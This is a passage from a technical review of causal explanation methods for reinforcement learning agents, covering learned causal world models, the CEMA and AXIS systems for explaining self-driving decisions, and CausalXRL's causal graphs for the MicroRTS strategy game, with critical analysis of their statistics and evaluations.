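*Boosting Efficiency in Task-Agnostic Exploration through Causal Knowledge* (2024) also warns that too little data can lead causal discovery to underestimate the structure. One remedy is to use the graph to guide the agent's exploration, much as Madumal and colleagues had proposed. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) uses a partly learned graph in this way and reports more accurate causal discovery as a result, including perfect scores in two simulated chemistry environments.

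### Readable graphs and accurate predictions

A graph with fewer arrows is easier to read, but each arrow removed also removes an input from the world model. The threshold η controls this trade-off, and the paper's main text is inconsistent about the effect of lowering it. One sentence links a smaller threshold to a sparser graph, while in another, lowering the threshold makes the graph denser and the predictions more accurate.

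The appendix supports the first version. A smaller η demands stronger evidence for each arrow, so the graph has fewer arrows and predicts less accurately, or at best equally well. Formally, if η₁ ≤ η₂, then

E[D(true ‖ predicted with η₁)] ≥ E[D(true ‖ predicted with η₂)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. This holds for perfectly fitted models, which can simply ignore a useless input. With limited data, extra inputs can do harm, as the game time did when the system relied on attention alone.

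To train agents, Yu and colleagues used thresholds of 0.1 in CartPole, 0.15 in Build-Marine, 0.3 in the version of LunarLander with separate on/off engine commands, and 0.4 in LunarLander-Continuous. A threshold of 0.4 is very lenient because it could let through up to about 40% of variables that have no effect. They made the LunarLander-Continuous graph that they present as an explanation separately from the training experiment, using a threshold of 0.05 and a new model fitted to an agent they had already trained.

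### What the causal model cost the agent

During training, the agent plays real games. The system periodically updates the graph and refits the world model, then trains the policy on short stretches of simulated play. Yu and colleagues compared this with training on two dense models, in which every current variable helps predict every next-step variable. One was an ordinary neural network, and the other used the same attention networks as the causal model but with every possible arrow in the graph. They also trained model-free agents.

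The causal model's learning curves were very close to those of the dense models on all four tasks. Agents trained with any of the world models learned faster than model-free agents in CartPole and the on/off version of LunarLander, and scored higher in Build-Marine. In LunarLander-Continuous, final scores were similar, but learning was more stable with a world model.

Using the causal model therefore reduced the agents' performance little or not at all in these experiments. But the tasks were small, with at most seven state variables, and the lenient thresholds in LunarLander may have left graphs not much sparser than the dense ones. The experiments don't show how training with the readable LunarLander graph would have affected performance. Build-Marine is better evidence, because the same learned model was used both to train the agent and to produce the explanation.

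The researchers argue that using the same model to train the agent and to explain it makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This is partly right. If the graph has no arrow from workers to money, workers brought in no money in the simulated games the policy trained on. A surrogate fitted to a finished agent has no such connection to the agent's training. But the policy is a separate neural network, and its choices can depend on variables that have no causal role in the game.

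Yu and colleagues show that the system can produce causal chains without a hand-drawn graph. They did not run a user study, so they do not show that the chains help people predict an agent's behaviour or find its faults.

### Later systems with learned causal models

*Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals* (Islam, Barua and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to an agent that controls a simulated mobile phone network. It uses a learned structural causal model of the network and its rewards to produce causal chains and counterfactual explanations. It reports "minimal loss in policy performance", consistent with the learning curves from 2023.

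*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage of varied data by adding a small random shift to each action of a trained agent and recording how the total reward changes. Because the shifts are random, they are real interventions, and the agent's habits can't confound them. The method then learns a causal model with only two nodes: the total reward and a single cause that summarises the states and actions of a whole episode. It chooses the summary so that the small model responds to the shifts roughly as the full system does.

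In one test, the method revealed that an agent swinging a pendulum upright did better clockwise than counterclockwise, although the task is symmetrical. A second agent sometimes let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the learned model correctly indicated which way it should have pushed. In a table tennis simulation, the method found that a robot arm had more trouble with balls that bounced close to the net or travelled towards the outside edge of the table. These findings explain why whole episodes go well or badly, so they don't explain why the agent chose one action over another. Small shifts also reveal only what happens near the agent's usual behaviour, so they can expose a weak counterclockwise swing but would be less likely to reveal the value of a strategy the agent never tries.

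## Causal explanations of driving decisions without a fixed graph

The graph learned in Build-Marine has the same six variables throughout a game, but in traffic, vehicles keep entering and leaving the scene. A graph with a node for each vehicle's speed might need 3 such nodes at one junction and 20 at the next, and an arrow from the car ahead would no longer apply once that car had turned off.

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024, first posted in 2023), Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues object that a structural causal model of a driving scene may need frequent recomputing and may grow too large to handle. They add that it is hard to include every relevant factor while keeping the model readable. Their system, CEMA, has no causal graph and needs only a model that can simulate the scene forward from a given moment, with some randomness.

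### A graph for kinds of objects

One approach is to draw causal arrows between kinds of objects. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024), in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, give the example of a StarCraft battle between marines and zerglings, in which every unit has a health, a position and an action. A single arrow from zerglings' actions to marines' health covers every zergling-marine pair, and all marines share one set of fitted predictors, so the model still works when the number of units changes.

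This requires the members of a class to be interchangeable, so that swapping all the attributes of two zerglings makes no difference to a marine. Cars might meet this condition if their attributes include position and speed, though an ambulance would probably need its own class.

The reply deals with changing numbers, but because the arrow covers every pair, it doesn't pick out the vehicle that mattered. It would show that other cars' speeds can affect a driver, and a passenger wants to know which of the 20 cars nearby prompted this lane change. (CausalXRL avoids the problem in its strategy game by counting units instead of tracking each one.)

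### How CEMA explains a lane change

In CEMA's main example, a self-driving car in the right-hand lane is approaching a junction, where it plans to go straight. Vehicle 1 cuts in front of it from the left lane and slows down to turn right. The self-driving car moves to the left lane, and a passenger asks why.

The driver is a planner called IGP2, not a trained network. It predicts where the other vehicles are heading, then searches through sequences of manoeuvres for one with a high reward. The reward has separate components for journey time, acceleration, collisions and reaching the goal. CEMA explains the planner's choice in four steps:

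1. Roll the scene back to a moment before the lane change.
2. Simulate 100 alternative futures from there, sampling a destination and path for each of the other vehicles. Record the car's rewards and whether it changes lanes.
3. Compare the futures with a lane change to those without one, and rank the differences.
4. Turn the top-ranked causes into a sentence with a rule-based text generator.

The third step produces two rankings. To rank the car's goals, CEMA calculates the difference in each reward component's average between the two groups of futures. To rank the influence of other vehicles, it describes each future by yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 decelerates", and fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from them. The features with the largest weights count as the main causes. This follows a psychological theory by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas, in which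 people imagine alternatives close to what happened and choose the causes that correlate with the outcome across those alternatives.

The table gives invented results for 100 futures.

| What vehicle 1 does | Futures | Car changes lanes | Journey time with a lane change | Journey time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 60 | 54 | 12 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Drives on | 40 | 4 | 11 seconds | 10 seconds |

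The car changes lanes in 90% of the futures where vehicle 1 slows down and in 10% of the others, so the slowing gets a large weight. For a vehicle that made no difference, the two percentages would be similar.

In the real example, CEMA first answered that changing lanes would decrease the time to the goal. When asked why, it answered that vehicle 1 would be slower than the car, and then that vehicle 1 would decelerate and turn right.

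CEMA samples the other vehicles' paths, so a correlation between those paths and the car's choice is better evidence of a cause than the same correlation in a recording of past driving. The evidence for "slower than us" as a cause is weaker, because CEMA measures relative speed partly after the lane change begins. If the car had stayed behind vehicle 1, it would have had to slow to that vehicle's speed, so the difference in speed may be partly a result of the lane change.

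The ranking of goals is more fragile. Gyevnar and colleagues model it on a randomised trial, but the algorithm as printed records whether a lane change occurs rather than assigning one at random. In the table, a lane change saves 4 seconds when vehicle 1 slows down and adds 1 second when it doesn't. But futures with a lane change take 11.9 seconds on average and those without take 10.9, because most lane changes happen when vehicle 1 slows down. CEMA would wrongly report that changing lanes lengthened the journey. In the paper's example, the difference had the expected sign. For questions about goals, CEMA rolls back only to just before the action, which probably helps because vehicle 1 has already cut in by then.

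### Checks on the causes

Gyevnar and colleagues compared CEMA's answers with expert explanations of four scenarios and judged that the two agreed. The expert explanations came from the paper that introduced the IGP2 planner, and two of that paper's authors also worked on CEMA. The experts therefore knew how the planner worked, but they weren't independent. Gyevnar and colleagues also didn't score the agreement numerically.

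To test CEMA on larger scenes, the researchers added vehicles that didn't affect the car's decision. The lane-change scenario grew to 20 vehicles and 180 features, and CEMA still ranked the same main causes highest. Two other scenarios grew to 16 vehicles. The fourth, a roundabout, had room for only four or five, so it hardly tests scale.

CEMA also identified the causes correctly from far fewer than 100 futures. In a further test, the researchers made the predictions about other vehicles steadily less informative with the formula

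φᵢ = (θᵢ + α) / (1 + dα)

where θᵢ is the predicted probability of path i, d is the number of paths and α sets the amount of smoothing. With predictions of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 and the usual α of 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. At the largest α tested, 31.62, all three are about a third. The weights of the causes changed little. CEMA can therefore tolerate poor estimates of how likely each path is, but the test didn't include wrong paths or a wrong model of the car itself.

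### Ratings and trust

For a human baseline, the researchers asked 54 people in the United States to explain the car's behaviour in short animated videos. They selected 25 of the best explanations for each scenario. Another 200 people each watched two scenarios and rated 10 explanations for each, drawn from these 25 and five by CEMA. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold, with a note that they came from the car.

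The published coefficients imply these average ratings out of 5, for people with no experience of self-driving cars:

| | CEMA | Human |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's explanations in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| No explanations in bold | 3.09 | 3.10 |

CEMA's explanations did about as well as the human ones. The paper's text reports a significant advantage for CEMA when its explanations were not in bold, but the coefficients show a small advantage only when they were in bold, which let people know that they came from the car.

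Half the participants answered nine questions about their trust in self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and the other half answered afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group (p = 0.03). That group had seen a mixture of CEMA's explanations and human ones, so the difference can't be credited to CEMA. The p-value is also too low, because the statistical model treats one person's nine answers as independent. People who gave CEMA's explanations high ratings trusted self-driving cars more, but they may have liked the explanations because they already trusted the cars.

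The human explanations became a public dataset, HEADD, which covers 14 scenarios. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had 382 people evaluate 986 of the explanations. People rated explanations written in answer to a question about the car's goals, or about what influenced it, higher than descriptions of what would have made it act differently. The best predictor of an explanation's perceived quality was how much it seemed to refer to the car's goals. It made no difference whether the writer had been told that the car was self-driving.

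This supports giving the goal first, as CEMA does. It is also consistent with Miller's view that people ask contrastive questions, because the question about goals was about why the car took these actions "over different actions". People may want the answer to a contrastive question to state a purpose.

### AXIS: a language model asks the questions

CEMA samples futures without regard to which would be most informative, and the researchers had to encode each passenger's question by hand. Its successor, AXIS, uses a large language model to choose which futures to simulate and to encode the questions. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) let the model use four commands: add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently from a given time, and look up what one was doing.

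The model first receives the question and a text description of the scene. In each round, it chooses a command, reads the result of the simulation and drafts an explanation. It can stop once it has enough information and must stop after 10 rounds. It then writes a final answer.

In the paper's illustration of the lane change, the model removes vehicle 1, and the car stays in its lane. The model then puts vehicle 1 back and makes the car stay in its lane, which is slower and less safe. Together, these two interventions give the cause and the purpose of the lane change. The model also looks up vehicle 2, finds that it was giving way, and concludes that it had no influence. That conclusion rests only on observation, but removing vehicle 2 would have tested it. Removing one vehicle can also miss an actual cause if two vehicles each block the lane, as in the example of the two fires.

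The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on 22 questions about ten scenarios with up to five vehicles each. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for agreement with an expert description. It also used the explanation to choose the car's goal and next action from four options each. The baseline for each tested model was the same model without the simulator. The table gives the published accuracies as numbers of correct answers out of 22.

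| Model | Correctness, alone | With AXIS | Goals, alone | With AXIS | Actions, alone | With AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 13 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 11 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 11 |

The paper's headline 23% gain in goal prediction is relative, and for GPT-4.1 it amounts to three more correct answers. Across all five models, the judge identified 65% of goals with AXIS, 52% with the baseline explanations and 56% with no explanation. It predicted the next action correctly in 57%, 53% and 53% of cases, respectively. AXIS probably helped the judge work out where the car was going, but there is little sign that it helped predict the next action.

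The way the researchers selected the correctness scores favours AXIS. For each question, they reported the round whose explanation had the best combined score for correctness and preference, while the baseline had a single attempt. The preprint, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), also gives averages over all rounds for each scenario. Weighting these by the number of questions implies an average gain of about 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 for the selected rounds, and DeepSeek-R1's gain disappears. The average may understate what AXIS can do, since it includes early rounds in which the model had run few simulations.

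It is also unclear how well the judge substitutes for people. It marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, although AXIS was instructed not to include raw data. The judge rated three of the five models lower on completeness, detail, satisfaction and trust with AXIS than without it. The expert descriptions also contain at least one mistake. In the preprint's first scenario, the car moves right, but the description given to the judge says it moves left.

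AXIS did worst at explaining unusual behaviour. In one scenario, vehicle 1 stops as if to give way, then drives straight on and hits the turning car. The language models mostly failed to account for such irrational driving and never simulated another vehicle behaving irrationally. They also did poorly with vehicles hidden from view, even after a warning that there might be some. These failures matter because explanations would be most important for accidents and near misses, though newer language models may do better.

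### What the simulator has to get right

In both systems, the simulator does much of what a causal graph would otherwise do. The choices in CEMA's alternative futures come from the planner itself, so they are better evidence of what the agent's decision depends on than a surrogate's choices would be. A trained policy could in principle replace the planner in the simulator, but neither study tested one.

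The other drivers are harder to simulate. Both studies used simple simulated roads where algorithms drove the vehicles, but on a real road the simulator would have to predict how people react. To test learned models that forecast vehicles' movements, *CausalAgents* (2022) deleted vehicles that had no influence on the driver. The forecasting error usually changed by 0.1 metres or less, but sometimes by more than a metre, and by as much as 8 metres. If AXIS used such a model, removing an irrelevant vehicle could appear to change the car's path, and the explanation would wrongly name that vehicle as a cause of the car's behaviour.

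People still have to choose CEMA's features, much as they choose the nodes of a causal graph. CEMA also discards anything more than five seconds from the moment being explained. This works for a lane change, but it would miss the benefit of building a supply depot, which comes several minutes later.

Each answer covers one decision, and neither system combines the answers into a description of how the car usually drives. A safety engineer who wanted to know whether the car overtakes too readily would have to ask about many lane changes and look for a pattern in the answers.

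## CausalXRL: one graph for the strategy, one for each situation

Unlike CEMA and AXIS, CausalXRL covers an agent's general strategy as well as single situations. Zhang and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The method fits a global graph to many recorded games and derives a local model for any single situation. It only needs these recordings, so nobody has to draw the graph's arrows by hand or change how the agent plays.

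The main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game played on a 16 × 16 grid. Workers gather resources and build barracks, which produce three kinds of soldier.

| Unit | Cost | Hit points | Damage per attack | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 | 1 | 1 | Adjacent cells |
| Light | 2 | 4 | 2 | Adjacent cells |
| Heavy | 2 | 4 | 4 | Adjacent cells |
| Ranged | 2 | 1 | 1 | Up to 3 cells |

The trained agent plays blue. Its opponent, red, is CoacAI, the program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition.

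### Why the arrows have no action labels

In the simplified StarCraft II match, the agent gave one order at a time, such as "build barracks", so each arrow could be labelled with an action. In MicroRTS, every unit needs its own order. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, describe Gridnet, a network design that outputs an order for every map cell at once. The game ignores orders for cells where the player has no unit. The orders are also very basic, such as moving one cell north. Zhang and colleagues used an agent of this type for one of their global graphs.

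A player with ten units and six types of order has up to 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations of orders, before counting directions and targets. Many are impossible, but the list is still far too long to use as labels for arrows. A fall in the number of red Heavies may also result from dozens of orders by both sides. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider attaching a single action to an arrow between two such quantities ill-defined. They also object that viewers learn little from such arrows in these games.

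An action influence model records that barracks lead to soldiers only when the player trains some. Without the labels, CausalXRL's MicroRTS graphs can't represent that condition. They also can't be used to explain one unit's order, such as why a worker moved north.

### Choosing what to count

CausalXRL first converts each recorded step (a state, an action, a reward and a next state) into a short list of quantities that people understand. For MicroRTS, experts proposed using the number of units of each type on each side. Automatic methods can find such concepts, but Zhang and colleagues argue that people still have to group, prune and align the results.

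They describe a four-stage procedure for choosing the quantities:

1. Experts watch a sample of replays that includes ordinary play, failures, rare events and moments near large changes in reward. Each expert proposes quantities independently, with a definition and a reason for including each one.
2. The experts discuss conflicting proposals while looking at the same replay segment. A single expert can change the outcome by pointing to a situation in which a popular proposal fails.
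3. Each expert votes to accept, reject or merge each proposal. If they also state their confidence, the score is the confidence-weighted share of votes in favour, S = Σ cᵢvᵢ / Σ cᵢ, where vᵢ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
4. Programmers write rules that extract the accepted quantities, and check them against experts' annotations of unseen clips.

For example, if two experts with confidence 0.9 and 0.5 accept a proposal and one with confidence 0.6 rejects it, the score is 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7. The procedure sensibly guards against one researcher's blind spots, but the paper gives no scores or validation results from using it. The experts choose only the nodes, so they can't add arrows they favour, as someone drawing the graph by hand could.

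The system then replays the games and stores the quantities, adding a row only when they change. If the counts change 80 times in a game of 2,000 steps, the game contributes about 80 rows. "Next" in CausalXRL therefore means the next change in the counts, which could be one step or fifty steps away.

### Estimating one effect

The system considers every ordered pair of unit counts. Six unit types on each side give 12 counts, and 12 × 11 = 132 possible arrows. For each arrow, the first count is the "treatment" Z, the next change in the second count is the "outcome" Y, and the remaining counts are the covariates X. Elapsed game time is also a covariate, although the displayed local models omit it.

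The calculation follows the Rubin causal model, which imagines two potential outcomes for every situation: Y(1), what would happen with the treatment at a higher value, and Y(0), what would happen with it at a lower one. Only one of them ever occurs, so the system has to estimate the difference from other situations:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Here f is a model fitted to the stored rows, and x is the set of covariates describing the situation. The result is the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average difference among situations with the same x.

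For f, Zhang and colleagues use Bayesian additive regression trees, or BART. Chipman, George and McCulloch (2008), in *BART*, build the prediction by adding up many small decision trees:

Y = Σⱼ g(z, x; Tⱼ, Mⱼ) + ε

Each Tⱼ is a set of yes-or-no tests, Mⱼ lists the numbers at the ends of its branches, and ε is random noise. One tree might add 0.10 when blue has at least two barracks, and another might subtract 0.04 when red has more than three Heavies. By default there are 200 trees. Before fitting, the method assigns an 83% probability to a tree having only two or three end points and assumes that the numbers at those end points are small, so that no single tree can dominate the prediction.

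To fit the model, the algorithm repeatedly goes through the trees one by one, redrawing each at random to fit whatever the others leave unexplained. Each full pass gives one plausible version of f. After many passes, the spread of these versions indicates the uncertainty in the prediction and in any treatment effect calculated from them. The decision trees in Yu and colleagues' independence tests test only whether one variable helps to predict another, whereas BART also estimates the size and direction of the effect.

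The system rescales each count, so "0" in the formula means the average count and "1" means one standard deviation above it. If blue has one barracks on average, with a standard deviation of one, the formula compares two barracks with one. But if the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, it compares 1.4 barracks with 0.8. A tree that splits halfway between whole numbers treats both values as one barracks, so the estimated effect would be zero, however much the first barracks matters. Analysts can specify other values to compare, and probably should for small counts.

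### Keeping or dropping an arrow

The system keeps an arrow if the central 95% of the estimated effects lies entirely above or entirely below zero. Suppose one version of f predicts that the number of blue Ranged units will next change by 0.34 with two barracks and by 0.13 with one. The estimated effect is then 0.21. The table gives invented results for 40 such estimates. With 40 estimates, the central 95% is all but the lowest and the highest.

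| Possible arrow | Lowest | Second lowest | Average | Second highest | Highest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue barracks → blue Ranged | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.45 | Keep |
| Blue barracks → red workers | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.11 | Drop |

The second arrow's estimates are negative on average, but too many have the opposite sign, so the arrow is dropped. Blue's barracks could still affect red's workers, and more data might have shown whether they do.

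The paper doesn't make entirely clear what the estimates for the global graph vary over. The appendix describes them as draws from BART, so their spread would reflect uncertainty. But the printed algorithm also labels them by game step, and the text discusses grouping them by covariates, so the spread would also reflect real differences between situations. This affects which arrows the graph keeps. Suppose an extra Ranged unit reduces the number of red Heavies whenever there are any, which is half the time. If the system pools the estimates from all situations, half of them will be around zero and the rule will drop the arrow, although the effect is real.

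As an alternative in such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the estimates into clusters of similar situations and keeping the arrow if any cluster shows a consistent effect. They describe the standard rule as conservative because it aims to eliminate false arrows, but it doesn't correct for the number of arrows tested. If the intervals behaved like ordinary significance tests, about seven of the 132 possible arrows would appear by chance in a game where no count affected any other. BART's bias toward small effects should reduce that number.

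### What each graph can answer

The global graph shows which counts tend to affect which others across all the recorded games. An arrow from blue barracks to blue Lights, for instance, suggests that more barracks lead to more Lights. The graph has no weights, so it doesn't show how large each effect is.

The local model applies the same fitted trees to the counts in one situation. It repeats the 95% test for every pair and labels each arrow that passes with its average effect. The arrows therefore change between situations, and some can appear in a local graph but not in the global one. A viewer can ask how one count would change if another were higher, and by roughly how much.

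Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking how more blue barracks would change the number of red Heavies "along the causal chain". Multiplying the weights along the chain wouldn't give the right answer. Suppose a one-standard-deviation increase in barracks adds 0.21 Ranged units, and a one-standard-deviation increase in Ranged units changes red Heavies by −0.30. If the standard deviation of Ranged units is 1.5, then 0.21 units is only 0.14 standard deviations, and the effect along the chain is about −0.04. Even this assumes that a small increase has a proportionally small effect, which decision trees don't guarantee, so the chain is more useful for finding the direction of an effect than its size.

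### Why loops appear

In a local model that Zhang and colleagues present, blue Heavies reduce blue Ranged units, and blue Ranged units reduce blue Heavies. This forms a loop, which a structural causal model normally doesn't have because a variable can't be its own cause. The loop appears only because the diagram uses a single node for "blue Heavies" at all times. Each arrow in CausalXRL runs from a current count to a later change, so Heavies now affect Ranged units at the next change, and those Ranged units affect Heavies at the change after that.

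Loranchet and Assaad (2025), in *Orientability of Causal Relations in Time Series using Summary Causal Graphs*, call this kind of diagram a summary causal graph. They note that it may contain cycles even though the detailed graph, which has a separate node for each moment, has none. Many detailed graphs can share one summary, and the cycles make it harder to work out causal effects from the summary alone. CausalXRL's graph has less of this problem than most summary graphs because each of its arrows spans exactly one stored change.

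Zhang and colleagues interpret the loop as a trade-off in what the agent chooses to produce, which is plausible because the two resources spent on a Heavy can't be spent on a Ranged unit. But the treatment is the number of existing Heavies, not a decision to build one. The agent might stop making Ranged units because it has enough Heavies, or because it has run out of resources, which the unit counts don't include.

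The way the system stores its data could also produce the loop. Suppose blue's barracks make two Ranged units every 100 steps, however many Heavies there are. With few Heavies, there are two casualties in that time, so two of the four stored rows show a new Ranged unit. With many Heavies, fiercer fighting causes six casualties, so two of the eight rows show one. The average change per row due to production falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although production hasn't slowed. Adding elapsed game time as a covariate wouldn't correct this, because it records when a row occurred, not how long the next change took.

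### Barracks, Ranged units and enemy Heavies

In the paper's main example, a blue worker is building a barracks while red, which built its own barracks first, is producing a Heavy. The local model has a positive arrow from blue barracks to blue Ranged units, and negative arrows from both blue Ranged units and blue Heavies to red Heavies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that building a barracks and using it to produce Ranged units against red's Heavies is a promising strategy for blue. A few steps later, a Ranged unit from the new barracks destroys a red Heavy.

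The paper supports the choice of Ranged units with two weights, −0.88 for an arrow from blue Ranged units and −0.55 for one from blue Heavies, but doesn't name the arrows' targets. The weights come right after the description of the loop, which suggests that they belong to the two arrows between Ranged units and Heavies. A participant in the later expert study also mentioned comparing the two magnitudes to make sense of that loop. On this reading, increasing Ranged units holds back blue's own Heavies more than increasing Heavies holds back Ranged units, which has no bearing on how to fight red. The conclusion about strategy follows only if both arrows point to red Heavies.

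The size of the weights is also puzzling. As printed, the algorithm rescales the treatment but leaves the outcome as a number of units. A weight of −0.88 would then mean almost one fewer unit at the next change, which is a very large effect in a game where a count usually changes by one. The weights may be on another scale that the paper doesn't define.

The later destruction of a red Heavy is weak evidence for the chain. Ranged units are designed to shoot, so anyone who knows the rules would expect some of them to destroy Heavies. One success is also not enough to conclude that blue did better with a Ranged unit than it would have with a Heavy or two Lights.

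As an intervention, Zhang and colleagues made the agent produce more Heavies in the same situation, and a blue Heavy later destroyed a red one, as the local model predicted. An intervention is better evidence than a recording, but they report a single outcome and no comparison. The game can restart from the same position any number of times, so a stronger test would play it out many times with and without the extra Heavies, then compare the average number of red Heavies left. Kekić and colleagues based their method on random interventions of this sort, whereas CausalXRL learns its arrows from replays alone.

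### What unit counts leave out

The estimated effects are causal only if the data include every confounder. Formally, the treatment must be independent of Y(1) and Y(0) given the covariates, a condition called conditional ignorability. Zhang and colleagues assume that it holds, arguing that the stored quantities include all relevant state variables.

That is hard to accept for MicroRTS. According to Huang and colleagues, the agent receives 27 yes-or-no features for each cell: five for hit points, five for resources, three for the owner, eight for the type of unit and six for its current action. The unit counts use only the 11 features for owner and type, and discard each unit's position. The agent can respond to everything the counts leave out, and that information also affects what happens next.

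Position matters even in the paper's own example. A Ranged unit needs four shots to destroy a Heavy at full health, while a Heavy can destroy a Ranged unit in one blow. The Ranged unit can start shooting first from three cells away, but it will probably lose if the Heavy is in an adjacent cell. Suppose the agent makes Ranged units mainly when red's Heavies are far away, and other soldiers when the Heavies are close. Ranged units would then look more effective than they are, because the agent makes them in situations that already favour blue.

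Current actions matter too. When the example begins, a red barracks is already producing a Heavy. The agent can see that the number of red Heavies is about to rise, but the current counts are the same as they would be if the barracks were idle. If the agent responds by building soldiers, its soldiers will seem to cause red Heavies to appear.

Unit counts can still be useful approximations. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014) used the composition of two armies to estimate the chance of winning a battle and the average number of survivors. It recommended using these estimates to help an AI player decide whether to fight, and listed ignoring unit position as a limitation. Such a forecast can be right on average without identifying what caused any particular result.

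*Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) shows that even without confounding, the effect of a count can be hard to interpret, because two totals may differ in what they are made up of as well as in size. For example, if blue always places a single Ranged unit at the front but uses two to guard the base, going from one to two would appear to protect red's Heavies, even though adding a Ranged unit in either place would never protect them.

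Whichever counts are chosen, the formulas as printed exclude the outcome's own current count from the covariates. When the system estimates how blue Ranged units affect the change in red Heavies, it doesn't adjust for the number of red Heavies. Suppose each Heavy has a 10% chance of being destroyed before the next change, regardless of blue's Ranged units, and blue builds Ranged units in response to Heavies. When red has four Heavies, blue has three Ranged units and the expected change is −0.4. When red has none, blue has none either and the expected change is 0. The three Ranged units therefore seem to destroy 0.4 Heavies, although they have no effect. The other counts may partly compensate for the missing one, but it would be easy to include, and Yu and colleagues' method already includes it.

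BART can also misestimate effects when the data include every relevant variable. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* warns that flexible regression methods which predict well can give badly biased estimates of treatment effects under strong confounding. If the agent builds Ranged units according to some complicated function of the other counts, the number of Ranged units can stand in for that function. A method that favours small, simple trees may then attribute effects of the other counts to the Ranged units. The paper proposes estimating how the treatment depends on the covariates and giving that estimate to the outcome model as an extra input. Zhang and colleagues mention fitting a model of how the treatment arises, but their printed algorithms use only the outcome model.

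Better variables would address some of these problems. The elicitation procedure allows variables such as "resource pressure", "attack pressure" and "production capacity", which could capture part of what the counts leave out. But each addition would make the graph larger and harder to read.

### Changing the threshold

To see how stable the arrows are, Zhang and colleagues redrew an example global graph with the central 90%, 95% and 99% of the estimates. The table lists the arrows that disappeared at each step.

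| From 90% to 95% | From 95% to 99% |
|---|---|
| Blue base → blue workers | Red barracks → blue workers |
| Red worker → blue base | Blue Heavies → blue Ranged |
| Red barracks → red Heavies | Blue Ranged → blue Heavies |
| Red workers → red barracks | |
| Red Ranged → blue base | |

Both arrows of the Heavy and Ranged loop disappear at 99%, so by the paper's standard they are among the less stable ones. The loop remains in the local model, where the effect might be stronger than across whole games, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about the agent's overall priorities.

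The arrows lost at 95% are more revealing, because some of them can be checked against the rules of the game. Only bases produce workers, only barracks produce Heavies, and workers build the barracks. The standard 95% graph lacks an arrow for each of these real causal relationships on at least one side. The first is probably missing because a player nearly always has exactly one base, so the recordings contain few situations to compare. As with the missing arrow from workers to money in Build-Marine, a gap in the graph doesn't mean that the game has no such causal relationship.

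Raising the threshold removes arrows that might be due to chance, but it can't correct for a missing variable. With more data, the estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong number, and a confounded arrow easily passes the 99% test. With enough snapshots in the invented barracks data from the first section, the false link between the two sides' barracks would look certain under any method that ignored the stage of the game.

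### Behaviour and reasons

Zhang and colleagues call the graphs surrogates for the policy's behaviour, but in their plain-language summary for the conference they make the stronger claim that the graphs reveal "the reasons behind specific decisions in individual situations".

Some arrows do contain information about the agent. Barracks can produce Lights, Heavies or Ranged units, so a strong arrow from blue barracks to blue Ranged units reflects this agent's preference among the three. The graph for an agent that never built Ranged units would not have this arrow. The arrow from blue Ranged units to red Heavies depends more on the rules of combat and on how CoacAI handles its Heavies, and it might change against another opponent.

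Even an accurate arrow doesn't show why the agent acted. Huang and colleagues trained their agents with a reward of 10 points for a win and 4 for each combat unit produced, whether or not the unit achieved anything. An agent trained this way could build Ranged units simply to collect the 4 points. The Ranged units would still shoot red's Heavies, and the local model would contain the same chain from barracks to Ranged units to red Heavies. To distinguish this agent from one that builds Ranged units as a defence, an analyst could remove the red Heavies from the map and see whether the agent still builds Ranged units.

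## How CausalXRL was tested, on data and on eight experts

Zhang and colleagues measured how well CausalXRL's local models predict a trained agent's actions and how quickly the system builds its global graphs. They also asked eight experienced strategy-game players to use both kinds of graph in MicroRTS.

### Predicting the action from its parents

The tests on data used four environments. CartPole and LunarLander each have a single agent, PongDuel is a two-player version of Pong, and MicroRTS-Lite is a reduced form of MicroRTS. In each, the researchers ran trained agents for 200 episodes and recorded the steps.

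For these tests, the graph includes a node for the agent's action. If the graph is right about what the action depends on, the action's direct causes (its parents) should be enough to predict it, and the strongest arrows should come from the most informative parents. The test works as follows:

1. Find the arrows into the action in the local model for the current situation.
2. For each parent, fit a BART model that predicts the action from that parent and from the variables that the global graph doesn't count as causes of the action.
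3. Average the predictions, weighting each by the strength of the parent's arrow.
4. Compare the result with what the agent did.

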